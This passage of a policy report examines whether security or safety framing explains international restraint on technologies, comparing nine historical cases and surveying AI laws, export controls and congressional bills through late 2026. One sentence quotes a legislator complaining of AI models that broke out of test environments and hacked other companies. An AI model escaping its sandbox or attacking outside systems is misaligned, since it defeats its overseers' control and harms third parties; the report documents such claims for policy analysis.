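Rivalry with China matters to many voters. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of respondents thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Safeguards seem to be even more popular. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll with that result, but the Human Artistry Campaign, which paid for the poll, had an interest in the answer because it represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens.

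People may prefer international rules to national ones even for military AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, in which researchers varied the features of possible AI rules and asked people which they preferred. On average, people chose safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing, and stronger for military AI. This is only indirect evidence about framing, because the researchers varied the use of AI and not the argument for regulating it.

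### From survey answers to laws

All of these experiments are much simpler than a political campaign. People usually read one message once and answer straight away, so the lasting effect might be smaller than the one measured. But repeating a message over several years might have effects that a single article cannot.

Framing experiments also usually leave out opposing arguments. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, a researcher who had worked on climate experiments writes that "our studies likely overestimated framing effects", because people in real life also hear from those who oppose action. Something similar may apply to AI. A reader of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal test of arguments that AI is dangerous, remarked that adding counterarguments had reversed the effect.

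Even sincere agreement may have little influence on votes. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) reports a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name AI.

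The largest gap in this evidence is that it covers officials much less well than the public. These studies bear mostly on the agenda stage, when public concern can push a government to act. They provide very little evidence on the stage claim, which concerns audiences such as senators and defence ministries. Kennedy gave those audiences different reasons for the test ban from the ones he stressed on television, and their priorities may still differ from the public's. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

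Security arguments may lead to the opposite of restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have an almost irresistible reason to reject meaningful regulation. A security argument that has little effect on voters could therefore still have a large effect on policy, by persuading officials that safety rules would help China.

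## If framing was not decisive, what else explains success and failure?

Several conditions could produce restraint however people framed the danger. A cheap substitute makes a technology easier to give up. If only a few countries or firms make the technology, there are fewer to persuade and monitor. A powerful state that would gain by stopping on its own does not need to trust others to stop too, and armed forces seldom resist giving up something with little military value. If countries can detect violations without learning each other's military secrets, governments have less reason to fear cheating or spying. Harm that voters can see gives politicians a reason to act, and a regulator that already has legal power can act without waiting for a new law.

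The ozone case suggests how much substitutes matter, because the health warning was the same for every use of CFCs but the cost of replacing them varied. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that alternatives for cosmetic sprays were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own switch. For other uses, a team of experts estimated in 1987 that replacement chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but refrigeration and air-conditioning companies were still disputing the science ten years later.

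### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

Substitutes do not explain why countries keep to a treaty when each would rather leave the effort to others. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that because no world authority can make a country join a treaty or stay in it, a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Each member must do better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would respond. Members can threaten to punish a country that leaves, but punishment usually hurts the countries that impose it too. A more demanding treaty lets each member save more by leaving, so it needs a heavier punishment, and beyond some point the threat is no longer credible. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest when the possible gains are largest.

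Wide membership is weak evidence that a treaty has succeeded. Governments can get everyone to join by asking for very little, and a country may comply only because the treaty requires what it would have done anyway.

The Montreal Protocol included a threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out, which was to keep CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The same threat would work badly for greenhouse gases because making almost anything releases them, so customs officials would have to work out the emissions behind every imported product.

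Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, finds the comparison of the ozone and climate treaties in Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* plausible but incomplete, because it does not explain why governments wrote such different treaties. Anomaly attributes the difference partly to CFCs having fairly cheap and effective substitutes, which fossil fuels lacked. If he is right, the ozone treaty's trade restrictions were partly a result of low compliance costs, since governments that expect to comply cheaply can more readily threaten others.

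Problems also differ in how many countries must take part to solve them. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short statement of Barrett's argument, points out that one country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, while eradicating smallpox required every country, including Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort, which gives each country a reason to wait for the others. A ban on biological weapons is more like smallpox eradication, because one large secret programme can defeat its purpose.

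### Watching a rival without exposing yourself

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals rarely limit their weapons partly because inspectors may learn too much. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation, but they argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. A deal has to make cheating a bad bet for the state that might arm. Leaving out a discount for delay, the condition is:

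[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which limits how much the cheater can lose. G is what the cheater gains by getting the weapon, compared with being punished without it, and k is the cost of the programme.

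Suppose that S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other side needs at least a 44% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 15%, the other side needs at least a 76% chance of detecting it. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring.

Inspections make detection more likely, but they can also show a rival where to attack. If a state cannot safely accept as much openness as the other side needs, no deal is possible. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both states can arm.

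Their historical evidence includes the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build where spies could see them, but not armies or aircraft, because countries could quickly turn conscripts and civilian factories to military use. Checking limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard".

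Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that both concealed weapons work and protected him, and the United States was helping people who wanted to remove him.

A better inspection scheme can sometimes let countries check compliance without exposing their secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of permitted ones.

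Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the real obstacle is hostile aims, because China and Russia want to overturn the stability that American negotiators hope to preserve. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such aims don't matter if monitoring is good enough for the watching state to respond to cheating at once. But the model assumes that both governments want to avoid the cost of an arms race. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the more modest point that both sides must be open to some deal before enforcement becomes an issue. In 1946, Stalin probably was not open to one.

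### Nine cases compared

The scores below describe how things looked to the leading government when it made its decision.

| Case | Substitute | Few producers | Gain from acting alone | Low military value | Detectable without exposing secrets | Harm visible to voters | Existing legal power | Main framing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer, 1987 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Health, environment | Binding cuts, later a phase-out |
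| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Cost, noise, health | Subsidy ended |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Laboratory safety | Short pause, then guidelines |
| Landmines, 1997 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Humanitarian | Ban without the main military powers; five members later left |
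| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Security, health | Only underground tests allowed |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Mixed, including danger to humanity | American programme ended, Soviet one grew |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | National security, moral revulsion | Declared stocks destroyed, some use continued |
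| Atomic energy, 1946 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Humanity security against national security | No agreement |
| Climate change, 1992–97 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Environment, some security | Weak limits, rising emissions |

Many of these scores are debatable. Ozone scores "partly" on substitutes because sprays were cheap to replace but refrigerants were not. Biologists had no other way to recombine DNA, but weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories let them continue their work. Countries without hostile neighbours hardly needed a substitute for landmines, but Finland did and had none.

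Only a few states had large biological weapons programmes in 1969, but American officials feared that many poorer states could copy them. A pause in recombinant DNA work made accidents at home less likely but risked letting foreign laboratories get ahead. The United States suspended nuclear tests in 1958 but resumed them after the Soviet Union did, so the test ban is marked "no" for acting alone.

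Military value is the hardest column to score. Ozone gets "yes" despite the military uses of halons, because most CFCs had no military importance. The Soviet Union wanted recombinant DNA for weapons, and it still valued biological weapons after the United States no longer did. Governments disagreed about how useful landmines were. Nuclear warheads were extremely valuable in 1963, but open-air testing was less valuable once underground tests worked. Carbon dioxide is not a weapon, but armies depend on oil.

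The test ban gets "yes" on detection, although small explosions in remote places could have escaped notice. Minefields leave evidence, but stored mines are easy to hide. Chemical weapons inspectors could visit declared factories and still miss a small secret stock. Climate change gets "yes" because countries can estimate emissions without opening their military bases.

Most victims of landmines and gas lived far from the voters in the countries leading the negotiations. People could read about strontium in children's teeth but could not identify anyone it had made ill. Americans in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to a Japanese city but not to one of their own.

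For weapons, the legal power in the table is a president's or minister's power to order the state to stop its own work. Congress controlled the money for the supersonic airliner. The National Institutes of Health controlled research grants but not private companies. Inspections of private chemical plants needed a new law. American lawyers disagreed about whether existing air pollution law covered carbon dioxide.

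Only the substitute column separates the two failures from the other seven cases. That fits the theories, but it could easily be a coincidence. If a condition is missing in exactly two of nine cases, the chance that those two are the failures is 1 in 36. With seven unrelated conditions of this kind, the chance that at least one matches the failures by luck is about 18%. The true chance of a false match is probably higher, because whoever fills in such a table already knows how the cases ended.

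### Ozone and climate change side by side

Ozone depletion and climate change are useful to compare because they have so much in common. Sunstein notes that rich countries caused most of both problems, the gases stay in the air for a very long time, no country can solve either problem alone, and people not yet born will bear much of the harm. The same governments negotiated over both within about a decade.

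The United States and Europe also switched positions. In the 1980s the United States pressed for cuts in CFCs while the European Community wanted to wait for more evidence. By the late 1990s Europe wanted limits on greenhouse gases and the United States refused them. Expected costs, which Sunstein stresses, explain this reversal better than a lasting national preference for caution or environmental arguments, which cannot account for a change in position.

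Climate change had more security language than ozone but got weaker limits, which also counts against the idea that stronger security language brings stronger limits. But the comparison cannot show which other difference mattered. Ozone had better substitutes, fewer producers, a gain from acting alone, a more visible harm and a regulator with clearer powers. Any one of these might have been enough, or several might have been necessary together. To separate the effect of substitutes from that of the number of producers, for example, researchers would need a pollutant that many countries made and could cheaply replace. The comparison also cannot show whether the climate treaty would have been even weaker without its security language.

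### Why nine cases settle so little

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and nine cases cover at most nine of them. More treaties would help, but there are few. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major agreements outside nuclear arms control since the Second World War that required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which its members have abandoned.

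Writers also tend to pick cases they have heard of, and these are mostly successes. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), for instance, cites limits on landmines, blinding lasers, exploding bullets and weapons in Antarctica as successful arms control. Such lists seldom include technologies that nobody managed to negotiate about.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver weapons, whether or not anyone agreed to limit them. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses look alike, a rival needs intrusive inspections to check compliance, and when the technology is widely used, those inspections expose many other secrets. Five technologies have both problems, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology.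 Of these five, only biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no way of checking compliance.

This is stronger evidence than a list of well-known treaties, but it covers only weapons, so it cannot explain the ozone agreement, and it does not settle every dispute about weapons. The cause of success is hard to isolate even when the two rivals are the same and the weapons are similar. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles, which had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like rockets for space exploration.

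The framing column is also hard to interpret, because most treaties had several justifications. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty appealed to supporters of disarmament, of a stable balance and of American advantage. Military organisations came to see even ozone depletion as a national security risk, according to Andersen and colleagues, some of whom worked on the phase-out. They date this from 1986, but the military conferences they list began in 1991, three years after the Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol.

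Campaigners also choose their framing to suit the circumstances. *Rethinking the Unthinkable Arms Control in the 21st Century* (2019) describes how, after the Cold War, supporters of deep nuclear cuts presented them as necessary for strategic stability, while policy makers had become more worried about terrorism and the spread of weapons. Opponents of CFCs could talk about skin cancer because CFCs threatened to cause it. If campaigners can make a health argument mainly when the harm is easy to picture, they may succeed because of the harm rather than the argument they chose.

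### How framing can change the conditions

Framing may still have had large effects that the table does not show, such as influencing which ministry led and what evidence it looked for. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department promoted the ozone treaty, and the study that helped end the dispute in Washington counted cancer deaths and costs. A defence ministry in charge of the same negotiation would probably have asked whether the Soviet Union could cheat and what the armed forces would lose. The answers might have been reassuring, but finding them would have taken time and given more people a chance to object.

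Framing also affects whose objections count. Landmine campaigners made commanders defend the weapon's usefulness in public, where the harm to its victims also counted. In the Soviet Union, the military objected to inspections on security grounds, but Coe and Vaynman report that in the mid-1980s political leaders decided the armed forces were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Inspections became acceptable partly because the leaders stopped deferring to the military about what was dangerous.

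An argument can prompt people to develop the substitute that later seems to explain the outcome. After the warnings about skin cancer, Americans boycotted CFC sprays. The household products company SC Johnson switched to other propellants and advertised the change. The regulations that followed gave chemical companies a reason to look for replacements. Fear of fallout likewise encouraged countries to develop underground testing. A researcher who compared only cases with equally good substitutes would miss this effect.

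Coe and Vaynman's model does not include framing, but their condition suggests how framing could matter between rivals. In the example above, the watching state needed a 44% chance of detection. Suppose a humanity security framing convinces both governments that an arms race would be twice as costly, so that S rises from 10 to 20. The necessary chance then falls to 17%. If a national security framing instead makes the weapon seem more valuable and raises G from 60 to 80, the necessary chance rises to 67%. Real governments do not calculate like this, and no one has measured how much an argument changes either number. Still, the example suggests that security arguments can make restraint easier or harder, depending on whether leaders fear the arms race itself or losing it.

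### The three claims against the table

If ozone loss counts as a potential catastrophe, the ozone case is strong evidence against the strict claim. Governments limited ozone-depleting chemicals without an accepted security framing, and six of the other conditions were clearly present.

The strategic-technology claim is harder to judge because the relevant evidence is missing. It concerns technologies that states see as a source of power, and atomic energy in 1946 is the only case the table marks with a plain "no" for low military value. That attempt used a humanity security framing and failed. The table contains no leading state that gave up something it considered militarily vital, for any reason. Among smaller states, Finland came closest by giving up landmines, but it has since reversed that decision. This pattern would appear if security arguments were necessary, but also if states simply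 kept the weapons they value most.

The stage claim needs a different comparison, because each row of the table covers a treaty's whole history. The United States Senate approved four treaties in the table that set binding limits. It also approved the 1992 climate convention, but that set no binding limits on emissions. Among the four, security arguments were prominent in the votes on the test ban and chemical weapons, and had little importance for ozone or biological weapons. In the test ban and chemical weapons votes, senators had to decide whether a rival could gain by cheating. That question hardly arose for refrigerants, or for biological weapons, since the United States had already destroyed its own. All four votes fit a narrower stage claim, that a treaty needs a security argument at ratification when legislators believe a rival's cheating would leave their country weaker.

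## How has AI risk been framed, and what has each framing produced?

No treaty limits the most powerful AI systems, so the evidence on AI comes from national and state laws, executive orders, export rules and company decisions. Democracies have justified most of their binding rules on developers in their own markets on grounds of product safety, consumer protection or concern about electricity and water. National security arguments led to strong limits early, but these applied to China, and the White House did not begin checking American models before release until 2026. Arguments about human survival have influenced what governments discuss and have led to several bills, but no major law rests mainly on them. Most of these measures have more than one justification, so sorting them by framing takes some judgment.

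### How American officials talk about AI

In the twenty-five statements examined in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, speakers' choice of words was closely linked to the remedies they had in mind. The researchers labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often two codes appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic".

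In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20% of the labels and "militarization" less than 2%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3% and "militarization" 11%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Technical organisations mostly wrote about humanity as a whole. Two of the statements used neither threat nor risk language.

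The researchers think an institution's mandate influences its language. They suggest the president's politics may also matter, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term. Twenty-five documents are too few to tell the two explanations apart. The researchers looked for government documents that discussed security or technological risk, so the counts cannot show how common such discussion is.

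A policy's language also doesn't reliably show what legal powers it uses. Biden's order spoke of risk, but it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their training and test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. According to the study, reporting duties like these belong to normal politics, as they do for medicines and aircraft, but governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

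### Human survival

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. No leading company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it.

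Officials took up the warning quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). In November Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes. This response is probably the nearest AI has come to macrosecuritization, but no emergency measures followed. The institutes tested models with the companies' permission and could not stop a release.

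California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have required safety testing, created an oversight board and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, including harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used.

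Bareis and colleagues regard the bill as an example of a debate that has lost touch with evidence. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims based on speculative assumptions about growth and machine minds, with little attention to infrastructure or the power of large companies. They also complain that such warnings draw attention from present harms. This complaint has some merit in the case of legislators, who can pass only so many bills, but experiments have found no such effect on the public. The papers they reviewed date from before October 2024, so the review offers little evidence about later warnings.

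Campaigners made more specific demands in 2025. In September more than 200 prominent people and several dozen organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country should allow. In October the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. The campaign group ControlAI approached British legislators one by one, and by December more than 100 had backed binding rules for the most powerful systems. In its statement to them, ControlAI warned of extinction and said superintelligence would also endanger national and global security. The government had promised such rules in 2024 but had not introduced a bill.

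In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in the United States Congress, as a direct response. The bill would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors. This is less than the signatories wanted, because monitoring does not slow development.

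Senator Bernie Sanders's far stronger bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry, according to Maura Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Barrett also reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act.

A third bill mixes the two security framings. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Lieu wants to prevent catastrophic harm from the AI itself, but the official who could order a shutdown in some emergencies would work in the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

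All three bills target American developers, as one would expect when the danger is framed as coming from the technology rather than from a rival. None has become law. Other AI bills got further. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that eleven had passed committee, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### National security

#### Limits on China

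The longest-running American restrictions on AI are export controls. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Its main stated reason was that China would use them to modernise its armed forces. The controls don't limit how many chips American companies can buy or what they can train, so they restrain only rivals.

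In December 2025 Trump moved to loosen the controls. He said that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, could sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales also argued from security, saying that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Framing AI as a national security issue therefore did not settle even whether the United States should restrict chip sales to its main rival.

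Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries without importing a chip. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely lost access to rented computing power abroad. If that estimate is roughly right, the rule could slow a foreign developer more than any American law has slowed a domestic one.

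Congress has considered other measures of this kind. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let American companies share information about "distillation attacks", in which a foreign developer trains a model on a better model's answers. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) describes these attacks as a national security risk. The bill would protect American models from copying but would not limit what they can do.

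#### From safety to security

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used regulation "under the guise of national security". But he also told the centre to study cybersecurity and biosecurity risks and assess foreign adversaries' AI systems.

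The two governments gave nearly opposite explanations but kept much of the same testing, which relied on voluntary agreements with developers in both countries. Neither institute gained the power to block a model when it was renamed, so Britain is a clear example of a government using security language and doing security work without restraining AI development.

In 2026 the American government changed how it treated the country's AI developers. In a June executive order, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats this as a reversal. In September he ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026)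 reports that technology executives signed a separate accord with the same phrase in its name. Less than a week before the September order, Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence.

At the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The arrangements that followed were still fairly demanding. Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vance and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), a licensing system that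 required approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

This partly fits the expectation in the study of speech acts that close control over capable systems would need a security framing. An intelligence official leads the work, and Congress has not passed a law requiring it. But the administration's actions on AI are better documented than its reasons, and several explanations are possible, including public alarm and the companies' own requests for rules. The checks are also a weak restraint, because a president can drop them without Congress as easily as introduce them.

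Some advocates explicitly argue for self-restraint on security grounds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes treating AI as the United States treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Health, defence and intelligence agencies would help set a common scale of hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and more dangerous models would need stronger safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, an arrangement modelled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. The framework also contrasts AI developers, which police their own safety, with arms makers, whose work is overseen by Pentagon staff inside their factories. The proposal shows that national security language can support limits at home, though no legislature has adopted it.

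### Product safety, health and rights

The European Union's AI Act applies the approach of European product law to AI, sorting systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It has been in force since August 2024 and takes effect in steps:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
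| August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine those developers |
| December 2027 (postponed from August 2026) | Most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| August 2028 (postponed from August 2027) | Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The part of the law relevant to catastrophe covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code explains how to comply and addresses the risks that models will help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that people will lose control of them.

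The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot explain it as a whole. The statement may have influenced the rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators settled in late 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, later chaired one of the groups that wrote the code.

The EU AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies the same rules to every company that offers its models in Europe, but most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so European legislators were restraining other countries' companies more than their own.

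#### American states

Newsom signed SB 53, a California bill on advanced AI, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The new law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out the law will influence rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

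SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 had failed, and its supporters spoke of transparency and evidence rather than catastrophe. But it also asked for much less. It dropped SB 1047's testing requirement and liability for catastrophic harm, and large developers already published much of what it demanded. The comparison therefore cannot show whether SB 53 succeeded because of the wording or the lighter requirements.

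New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. In June 2025 legislators passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text closer to California's before signing it in December. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

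These laws address catastrophic risk, but on a smaller scale than the word suggests. California's threshold is a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, which is the scale of a bad industrial accident. State laws also count only harm from a "single incident". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that one federal draft lacks this condition. Skin cancers from ozone loss would not have met the state definition, because they accumulated over decades and not from a single incident.

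Other laws address serious but not catastrophic harms. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. In Congress, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have proposed federal rules on chatbots and children. Concern about rivalry appears even here. In *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, from his office, Curtis promises to protect children while preserving American leadership in innovation.

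### Electricity, water and noise

Local governments have limited AI without judging its capabilities. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water and power. The same month St Charles, Missouri, halted all data centre applications for a year, partly to protect its drinking water.

States have mostly regulated the burden that data centres place on electricity customers and the grid. A 2025 Oregon law puts data centres in a separate class of electricity customers, so that households do not pay for power lines that data centres need. A Texas law from the same year requires large new users to be able to disconnect when the grid is short of power. In Ireland, where data centres use about a fifth of the country's electricity, the grid operator largely stopped approving new ones around Dublin for several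 years.

These limits restrain a state's own developers, and people accepted them without any reference to security. Their effect on dangerous capabilities is doubtful, because a company can build elsewhere. The developer of the Tucson project then pursued it outside the city, with a cooling system that needs less water. A national limit on data centres would be harder to avoid, but companies could still use their existing computing power for the riskiest research.

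### Three bills in Congress

In late 2026, members of Congress put forward three broader proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Reasons its sponsors have given | Main power over American developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk, clear rules for companies, American leadership | Government may block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
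| MONITOR Act | Danger to humankind, the economy, national security and jobs | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Public safety, critical infrastructure, national security, companies' failure to police themselves | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The reasons listed for the FRONTIER Act come from an earlier version, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. He said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its text, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), defined catastrophic risk using California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

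The July bill would also have overridden some state laws. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that companies needed uniform standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the states would lose their powers at once, while the private auditors meant to check the companies would take years to establish. It also objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill to address both objections, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

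Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "much-needed oversight" of the most dangerous AI development. He had explained his reasons more fully in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that he had heard about an "existential threat to humankind" for years, but he also discussed employment, taxes, energy costs and Congress's failure to regulate social media. He mentioned China once, to warn against regulating in a way that gave ground to Chinese companies.

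The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act spoke more like regulators. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs began by saying that no industry should police itself, and complained of models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. She listed national security among the things at risk. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said developers should have to "show they've done their homework". None of the three sponsors mentioned China or extinction, although theirs is the bill that would let the government limit the pace of AI development.

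That is some evidence that legislators can propose strong self-restraint without making security their main argument, but not that they can pass it. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation, and a bill would need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to become law.

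The references to rivalry with China in Obernolte's and Schiff's statements play much the same part as the promise of more underground tests did in 1963. They reassure people who worry that a limit will weaken the country, but are not the reason for the limit.

### What companies have given up

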